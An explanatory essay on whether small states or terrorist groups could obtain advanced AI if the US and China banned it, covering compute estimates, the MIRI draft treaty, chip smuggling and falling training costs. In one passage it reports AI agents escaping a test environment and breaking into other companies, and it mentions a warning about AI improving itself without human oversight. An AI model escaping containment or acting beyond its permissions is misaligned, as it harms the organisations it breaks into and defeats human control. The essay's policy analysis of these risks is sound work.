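# How advanced AI could reach small states and terrorist groups if the major powers banned it

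## The actors, the inputs to AI, and where talk of a ban stands

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some scientists and public figures want governments to stop the development of much stronger ones, at least for a time, and a natural place to start would be an agreement between those two countries. No such agreement exists. If one did, the rest of the world would stay outside it until it joined, and one objection to a ban begins from that fact. The objection runs in three steps:

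1. A ban binds the governments that sign it and the companies those governments can police. It binds nobody else.
2. The capability stays within reach of others, because training gets cheaper, researchers have published many of the methods, and people can copy or steal finished models.
3. A ban would put AI scientists out of work, and some of them could help an outsider get there.

If all of this holds, a small state or a terrorist group could acquire advanced AI after the major powers had given it up. But someone can accept one step and reject the next. The claim about scientists is the most speculative, because no ban has ever put AI researchers out of work and the closest evidence comes from old weapons programmes. LinkedIn figures that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) put the staff of three leading developers,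 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at 26,259 in July 2026. Far fewer people than that would need a new employer, because many of the staff work in sales, recruiting or accounting, and a ban on the most advanced models would leave plenty of other AI work.

### Who stands outside

An *outside actor* is a small state, terrorist group, criminal group or individual that an agreement among the major powers does not bind, or binds only formally. A *non-party state* is one that has not joined a given agreement. A government that signs an agreement but lets a forbidden project run on its territory is both a party to the agreement and, in practice, an outside actor.

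These actors have little else in common. Even a poor state has tax revenue, ports and a power grid. It can offer foreign scientists a salary, a passport and a legal employer, and it can build a data centre that no foreign police force may enter. But having territory also makes a state easy to find and punish, through sanctions or, in the extreme case, bombing. Its rulers normally want to stay in power, so threats can work on them. They would want advanced AI for mostly the same reasons as larger states: economic growth, military strength and a stronger position in negotiations.

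A terrorist group usually has far less money than a small state, and rivals or armies contest whatever ground it holds, so it would struggle to run a large industrial site for months. It also needs much less, since one successful attack may be enough for its purposes. Leaders who expect to die are also hard to deter. Criminal groups can be rich, but they want profit, so renting or stealing a tool is more attractive to them than building one, and they have little reason to wreck the economy they live off. An individual typically has neither money nor land, though an employee of an AI company may have a password or something else that is more useful than either.

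### How developers build a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*, and a fairly short program that combines them with what the user types. Developers set the weights in two stages.

In *pre-training*, a model goes through an enormous collection of text and other material, predicting each fragment from the ones before it. Each wrong guess leads to a small correction to the model's weights. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers make it useful in *post-training*. They give it examples of good answers, then set it problems in mathematics, programming and other work, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring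 attempts more likely. Much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also happens at this stage.

After training, the weights are a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without having paid for the training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Running a trained model, called *inference*, takes a tiny fraction of the training computation for any one answer, but running thousands of copies all day on hard problems still takes a great many chips.

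Developers need chips, data, methods and people. Chips supply *compute*, the computing power for training or running a model. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a common estimate for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of weights in use for each fragment of text and D the number of fragments. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion fragments of text comes out at about 10^26 FLOP. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs around 10^15 FLOP per second at best, and a big run might achieve 40 per cent of that. So the example takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or roughly 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. With cooling and supporting equipment they would draw something like 40 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town. A run a hundred times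 smaller needs about 290 chips for the same 100 days, and those would fit in one room. Since developers use many kinds of chip, analysts add them up in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

Data means text, code, recordings, worked solutions that people write for training, and the outputs of other developers' models. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It lets a follower gain some of the capabilities a leader paid to develop. Washington has already accused China of malicious efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

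*Algorithmic progress* is the year-to-year improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. If a better method halves the requirement, the 29,000-chip project above needs only 14,500 chips. Actors with less compute can then reach a capability that was out of their range, which researchers call the *access effect*. An actor with fixed compute, including the leader, can also reach a higher capability, which is called the *performance effect*. A newcomer can therefore reach last year's frontier and still be behind the leaders. If the leaders obeyed a ban, the frontier would stop advancing or advance more slowly, and the newcomer could catch up.

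Besides written knowledge, people contribute *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that is gained by practice, hard to write down, and passed on mainly by working together. An example is knowing how to tell a training run that is going wrong from one that merely looks odd. The more AI development depends on tacit knowledge, the more it matters who hires the people who have it. Chips, data, methods and people together determine an actor's *breakout time*, the time it needs to reach a forbidden capability once it starts trying.

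### Four levels of capability

"Getting advanced AI" can mean at least four things, and arguments about proliferation often slide between them.

*Using* a model requires either an account with a company that hosts it or a downloaded copy and some hardware to run it on. The company can watch for abuse and close accounts, but nobody can recall a copy that has been downloaded.

*Adapting* a model means training it further to change its weights, either to specialise it for a task or to remove its refusals. This requires access to the weights (or a company that sells the service), a modest amount of data and some skill. It typically costs very little compared with the original training.

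*Training a model near the frontier* is a much larger undertaking. It requires the chips, power and data, and a team that has done it before or can learn quickly.

*Building superintelligence* means building AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers have no established method for doing this, so any estimate of what it would cost a small state is a guess.

Evidence that an actor has reached one level of capability is weak evidence that it can reach the next. A gang that runs a downloaded chatbot has not shown that it could train one, nor has a country that trains a respectable model two years behind the leaders shown that it could build superintelligence. A terrorist group might do serious harm just by using a model, in which case a ban on superintelligence would neither cause nor prevent that harm.

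The separation between using AI and building it could weaken if AI models can do AI research, because an actor with a strong enough model would need to hire fewer scientists. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company also warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. A thief with a copy of such a model would still need chips to run the research and train the successor, so building AI would remain harder than using it.

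Since September 2026 the US administration has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an official American text on "super intelligence" may be about ordinary chatbots.

### What governments and companies have agreed

As of early December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China forbids, caps or slows the training of any AI model. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, has drafted an international agreement. Governments and companies did much less in 2026 than either proposal calls for.

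Non-state actors came up early in the US-Chinese talks on AI. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Officials warned that criminal or terrorist organisations could use it to attack the financial system, AsiaOne reported. On 14 May, during President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as Avcioglu (2026) quoted him. His remark was about groups possessing and using existing models, and did not cover small states. Bessent added that the Chinese were willing to talk because America was ahead. Five days later Beijing confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, though the foreign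 ministry's comments in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) were about development and governance in general. The Associated Press judged that little had come of it by mid-September.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

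The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating *when* developers within a given jurisdiction build AI above some specified level. A ban would forbid them to build it at all until the ban was lifted. Both apply only within the borders of the countries that adopt them. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote in a comment collected by Mowshowitz that the United States and China seemed to be all one would need to begin with, and that their commitment would obviously sway other countries. People who raise the proliferation objection more or less deny that this is obvious.

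On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then global coordination, which might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that training would continue throughout. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, whose foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify a Chinese promise. If he is right about verification, a ban would fail long before any terrorist group could undermine it.

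Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month. They agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An alert channel can help after something has gone wrong, but it does not limit what anyone builds.

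Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, were modest. Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting produced a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout. The Americans had not published their own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared, and the initial readouts contained no breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

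Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Back in Washington a day later, he said that the United States and China could establish safeguards together, and also that whoever wins in AI wins. In Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders went further on nuclear weapons than on AI, issuing a joint declaration that provides for dialogue on preventing nuclear proliferation, according to Global Times's *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

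Chinese policy also conflicts with any attempt to restrict AI to a few actors. Xi has urged other countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing nations build their capabilities, and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Chinese companies are also seeking wide adoption of their open models abroad. A ban that covered releasing the weights of strong models would require Beijing to reverse part of this policy, and people would still have any weights they had already downloaded.

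The most concrete step by a company came on 30 November, with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He still calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

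Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would reverse that order by pausing research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The length matters to the proliferation objection because an outside actor would have almost no time to assemble chips and a team during a pause of a few months, but could take advantage of a decade of falling training costs if the pause lasted ten years.

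## What a ban by the United States and China would leave outside it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a long halt. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it as a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on each, for a halt that might last decades. They want to stop superintelligence everywhere, so they had good reason to close the gaps they could see. Any gap that remains in their draft would probably remain in a weaker ban too.

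### What the draft would control

The coalition would begin with the United States and China, and other states would join later. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would keep a register of chips, send inspectors and adjust the limits as AI changed.

The limits on training depend on the total number of FLOP:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
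- From 10^22 to 10^24, a developer must hand over its code and data for review in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, although the technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training is illegal above 10^23.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that repeated that run would break the rules. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model, and because training methods improve each year, so the same compute produces a stronger model.

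Limits on compute have little effect unless someone knows where the chips are. Each member state would have 120 days to find every set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working together on one job. The rule would therefore still cover an owner who put 12 chips in each of ten buildings and trained one model on all of them.

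Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a moratorium at the same 10^24 FLOP ceiling two years before the 2025 draft, with regulation from 10^21 FLOP upwards and a yearly conference to review the ceiling. The earlier proposal was stricter in one respect, because member states would have given up possessing and using models above the ceiling as well as building them. Its hardware rules were much thinner. States would have reported their own large concentrations of chips, and the creation of an inspection agency was left to later negotiations. Miotti put no limit on how many chips someone could keep outside a monitored site. A state that wanted to cheat would only have had to leave a data centre off its list, a problem that much of the 2025 draft is meant to address.

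### From chips to training time

An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in the coarser 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so each chip does about 9.9 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and a run takes

t = C ÷ (n × 9.9 × 10^14)

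where C is the total FLOP, n the number of chips and t the time in seconds. With 16 chips and 10^22 FLOP, t is about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger, so the same 16 chips would need two years.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Deadline for registering clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |
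| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |

The deadlines and the times to 10^22 and 10^24 come from Scher and colleagues, and the times to 10^26 are their 10^24 times multiplied by a hundred. The earlier example of a 10^26 run, with 29,000 chips for 100 days, needed about two and a half times as much chip time because it assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation. All of these times are for a single successful run. A real project would also need chips for experiments and failed attempts.

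The 16-chip limit is effective against training a new model. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s would need two years to produce a model with a third of the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. The limit is less effective against further training of an existing model, because the compute ceiling for that is ten times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The same 16 chips would reach it in 73 days. A laboratory with a legal number of chips could therefore carry out an illegal post-training run in under three months, and inspectors would have no routine reason to visit.

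The registration deadlines roughly match the time clusters would need to reach 10^24. In most size bands, authorities would have to find the smallest clusters shortly before they could finish an illegal run. Bigger clusters in the same band could finish well before the deadline. A cluster of 5,000 chips, for example, would have to be registered by day 10 but could finish in under two and a half days. That may not matter much for one run at the ceiling, which Scher and colleagues do not expect to produce a dangerous model with 2025 methods. It would matter more if the owner used the ten days to move the chips elsewhere.

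### What would remain outside

A state that never signs has no duties under the draft. Members would promise to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against forbidden projects in that state, and they would normally refuse to sell it AI chips. It would keep the chips it had already bought. AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years, so the refusal to sell would eventually weaken it, but a state with a large stock when the ban began could do a lot of training before then. It could also rent chips inside member states, though inspectors would be monitoring how those chips were used.

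A member could also become a non-party by withdrawing. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions.

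Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing disputes its status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If that arrangement failed, the main source of new AI chips would be outside the ban.

Clusters that nobody has found would also escape the ban. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips are easy to locate from the buildings and the power they draw, and that intelligence services could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 1,000 of them use as much electricity as a large village before cooling, and could pass for a small factory. An owner might also try to link many small sites over the internet. Sixty-three sets of 16 chips have the raw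 computing power of a 1,000-chip cluster, although slow connections would waste much of it with today's methods. The draft outlaws such a network, but each site on its own would look legal.

Smuggling into China shows how many chips can go missing from the records. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. The research group Epoch AI later put the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. It reached that range in two ways, by tracing how chips left legitimate supply chains and by studying the vendors who resold them in China. Trade statistics also differ between countries, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

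Even China's total compute is uncertain, although China is the most closely watched buyer of chips in the world. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by counting chips, and a separate estimate based on the compute that Chinese models require came out almost the same. ChinaTalk considered the figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude, a margin far larger than ten thousand chips. A small state might not be able to buy chips as easily as Chinese companies did, since they had a great deal of money and a large domestic market of dealers, and a sudden order from a poor country would attract attention. But inspectors who started from these records could not be sure that they had found all the chips.

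Secret projects inside member states are harder to rule out than hidden chips in private hands, because the police who should be searching for the projects might be working for them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could deliberately undermine its own search. Their main remedy is the challenge inspection, in which the host must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. But each inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. No state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Foreign inspectors could also have less physical access to military and intelligence data centres, which are the most likely places for a secret project.

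A veto would look suspicious. Besides inspections, the draft relies on both powers continuing to spy on each other, and it gives informants a right to asylum. A project with thousands of chips needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build some once they saw what superintelligence could mean for their power. A small state could find signing and cheating more attractive than refusing to sign, since members can buy chips and non-members normally cannot.

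Finally, a ban would not remove already released models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had downloadable weights. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models and aim only to prevent large modifications. They focused on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's internal code, and an agreement that started today would have to deal with any models of similar strength already in circulation. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them.

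### The chips that other states already hold

If only the United States and China signed, a considerable amount of hardware would be outside the agreement from the start. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent elsewhere. Epoch AI also estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Eighteen per cent of the total sold is 3.6 million H100-equivalents, or 3.1 million using the lower world total of 17.1 million from Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI.

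These numbers are rough, because the shares run into 2026 and the totals stop at the end of 2025. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), so the rest of the world almost certainly holds more chips than it did a year ago, though its share may be shrinking. The Indian news site ABP Live reported in October 2026, citing Epoch AI's data, that 78 per cent of the capacity added in the first half of the year went to the United States.

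The states outside a two-country pact would have 3.6 million chips, enough for 360 clusters of 10,000. One such cluster, using one two-thousandth of the world's stock, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 117 days. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) puts the combined American and Chinese share at 90 per cent instead of 82. That would leave the other states with about 2 million chips, still enough for about 200 clusters.

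Some of the disagreement may arise because a chip in one country can be controlled by a company from another. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They run data centres in many countries, and Washington could order them to stop training abroad as well as at home, so a bilateral ban would cover more than the chips located in the United States and China. But the host government controls the police and the power supply, and could seize a data centre if it were determined enough.

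The 18 per cent is also spread unevenly. ABP Live reported that India has about 1.6 per cent of the world's AI compute, which would be around 320,000 of 20 million H100-equivalents. In theory that is enough for a 10^26 run in four days, but the chips belong to many owners who use them for other things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which once had some of the world's leading supercomputers, play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing. It adds that customers can rent many AI supercomputers remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

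The Gulf states have small populations but may soon hold a lot of AI hardware. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates received its first batch in May 2026, after assuring Washington that the chips would not fall into the wrong hands. Developers have announced a 5-gigawatt project there and three projects in Saudi Arabia totaling 3.5 gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists further projects in India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, for a total of almost 24 gigawatts, and warns that projects this large face a higher risk of failure than similar ones in the United States or Europe. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and supporting equipment, 5 gigawatts would run about 3.6 million H100s. The Abu Dhabi project alone, if finished, could therefore hold as much AI hardware as all third countries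 combined did at the end of 2025.

So a shortage of chips would not prevent perhaps a dozen middle powers from carrying out a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Most of them have close ties to Washington or Beijing and a lot to lose from a quarrel with both. For a poorer state, the hardware is an obstacle, though a government could overcome it. At the mid-2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost around $310 million, excluding buildings and power. Many governments could afford that if they found a seller.

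A terrorist group has little reason to train a model from scratch. A hundred H100s would cost about $3 million and take four months to reach the 10^24 ceiling. The resulting model would have less training compute than models the group could have downloaded for free before it started.

### How much time a pact would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest actor would take the lead, "likely in a couple of years". The 2026 conference version of their paper repeats both estimates.

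The first figure has held up reasonably well. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the US lead at around 6.5 months. This estimate is second-hand, but it is close to the first and based on different benchmark scores.

The second has much less support. It is a single phrase that cites public rankings of models, and it covers only the distance to the present frontier. Scher and colleagues say they do not know how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The gap could also change once the leaders stopped. A follower might gain from released weights, published methods or newly available staff, but it would lose the stream of new frontier models whose outputs it could copy. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimated that China would be about 13 months behind without such copying, instead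 of 6.5. A country that caught up would then have to advance on its own, with fewer chips than the leaders had.

If the estimate is roughly right, holdouts would hardly matter to a US-Chinese pause of one year, but a pause of ten years without other members would probably fail. Scher and colleagues want the longer pause, so they insist that it extend to all countries.

### Would holdouts make a ban futile?

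Many opponents of a ban argue that if a single capable country refuses to join, superintelligence will arrive anyway, and the countries that stopped will have given the lead to a government that cares less about safety. If they are right, a partial ban could be worse than none.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue first that a country that built a superintelligence would die with the rest, because nobody knows how to control one. A leader who understood this, they argue, would want a treaty too. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them against its enemies. They think people who expect defection are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per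 cent chance of killing everyone. They concede that a leader with those beliefs might go ahead.

That is a large concession, because many experts hold roughly that belief. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. A president who asked those researchers for advice could easily come away with odds that Yudkowsky and Soares would call reckless. The example of North Korea is also less reassuring than it looks, because its leaders held back only from using a weapon they had already built, and building a superintelligence would itself be the dangerous step.

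Their second argument is that pressure could deter a holdout even if it disagreed about the risk. Suppose the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their own survival was at stake, and said plainly that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who thought them mistaken would probably not want to test them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could mean using military force as a last resort.

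This argument is stronger, at least against states, which have much to lose and would struggle to hide 10,000 chips. The NPT also offers some encouragement. It has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues count only four countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside it: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which left. But Scher and colleagues do not think a ban on superintelligence could survive even one failure, let alone the four that the NPT survived.

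The pressure also depends on the great powers being frightened enough to apply it together, and in 2026 they were still arguing over whether to slow down at all. If they adopted a ban half-heartedly, to gain leverage in negotiations or to reassure worried voters, India or the Emirates would have little reason to leave their AI chips idle.

Neither argument applies well to terrorist groups, which are far harder to deter than states. A lack of chips is the main thing keeping them from building superintelligence, and it will stop them only as long as training a dangerous model takes far more chips than they could buy and hide.

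## How falling training costs let more actors in

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy. Four years later it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a simple model of who benefits when training gets cheaper. The model is relevant to a ban because training a dangerous AI system takes fewer and fewer chips.

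### The access effect and the performance effect

Training gets cheaper because chips deliver more computation per dollar and because better methods get more out of each computation. If i is the money an actor spends, b the computation it buys and p the performance of the finished model, then

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

where f_h stands for the state of hardware and f_a for the state of methods. Both functions rise over time. In these terms, the access effect lowers the i that a fixed p requires, and the performance effect raises the p that a fixed i buys. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had earlier described the same pair of effects for methods that need less data.

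Since every improvement produces both effects, small actors gain access without overtaking large ones. Pilz and his co-authors imagine a capability X that appears once a model passes some level of performance. At first nobody can reach it. As methods improve, the biggest spender reaches it, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual, by which time the biggest spender is far beyond X. The real gap is wider because leaders also raise their spending and keep their best methods secret. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

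When the leading developer reaches a dangerous capability first, governments get some warning. They can see what it does and use stronger models to build defences before weaker copies spread. Tucker and colleagues point out that defenders gain access too. A tool that finds flaws in software is as useful to an owner who wants to patch them as to a thief. The warning helps less in biotechnology, where Pilz and colleagues think attack may be much easier than defence. Some specialised biological tools also need so little compute that a small laboratory could build one first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

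A ban would change the order in which developers reach new capabilities. On some tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, followers catch up because the leaders have almost nothing left to gain. A ban would impose a similar ceiling on the leaders by law, while the access effect would continue for everyone else as training costs fell. The first outsider to reach the level where the leaders stopped could then go past it, and governments would be unable to learn from the leaders' experience what to expect.

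### Turning a yearly gain into a timetable

Let C0 be the training compute that a capability needs today, and g the factor by which better methods cut that requirement each year. After t years the capability needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, after four years. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could then do that training in nine days, compared with two years today.

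Turning the formula round gives the waiting time until a capability fits within a budget of B FLOP:

t = log(C0 / B) ÷ log g

If a leader reaches a capability with 10^26 FLOP and g = 3, a state that could manage 10^24 FLOP (100 H100s for about four months) would wait 4.2 years for it. Someone limited to 10^22 FLOP would wait 8.4 years.

A state with a large stock of chips might not have to wait long. With 10,000 H100s, it could already complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 117 days. If the ban had frozen the frontier at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the state would catch up with the same chips after about a year and a half at g = 3. After four years, a 10^26 FLOP run would achieve as much as an 8 × 10^27 FLOP run using the methods available when the ban began.

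Scher and colleagues argue that if the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, inspectors must monitor clusters a third as large each year to get the same assurance. After four years, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a fifth of one H100, roughly the power of a top gaming card. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore restrict efficiency research as well as chips.

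The formula can be used to estimate when a small actor could repeat the training of a present-day model, but not when anyone could build superintelligence, because C0 exists only for capabilities that somebody has already reached.

### How large is g?

The value of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard formula for a model's error at predicting text,

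L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which N is the size of the model, D the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods act like a steady yearly increase in N and D, and looked for the rate of increase that best fitted the evaluations. The compute for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, and somewhere between 1.8 and 6.3.

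The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the post-training that has driven much of the progress since. Estimates that try to include newer models are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* gives a reduction of about sixfold a year. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the reduction was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Aaron Scher, who wrote the draft treaty with three others, arrived at much higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on a weighted average. After considering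 other evidence, he guessed 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with an eleventh of the training compute. At that pace, g would be nearly 50. But the newer model generates long reasoning before it answers and produced about seven times as much text to complete the benchmarks, so part of the compute saved in training was used up in running the model.

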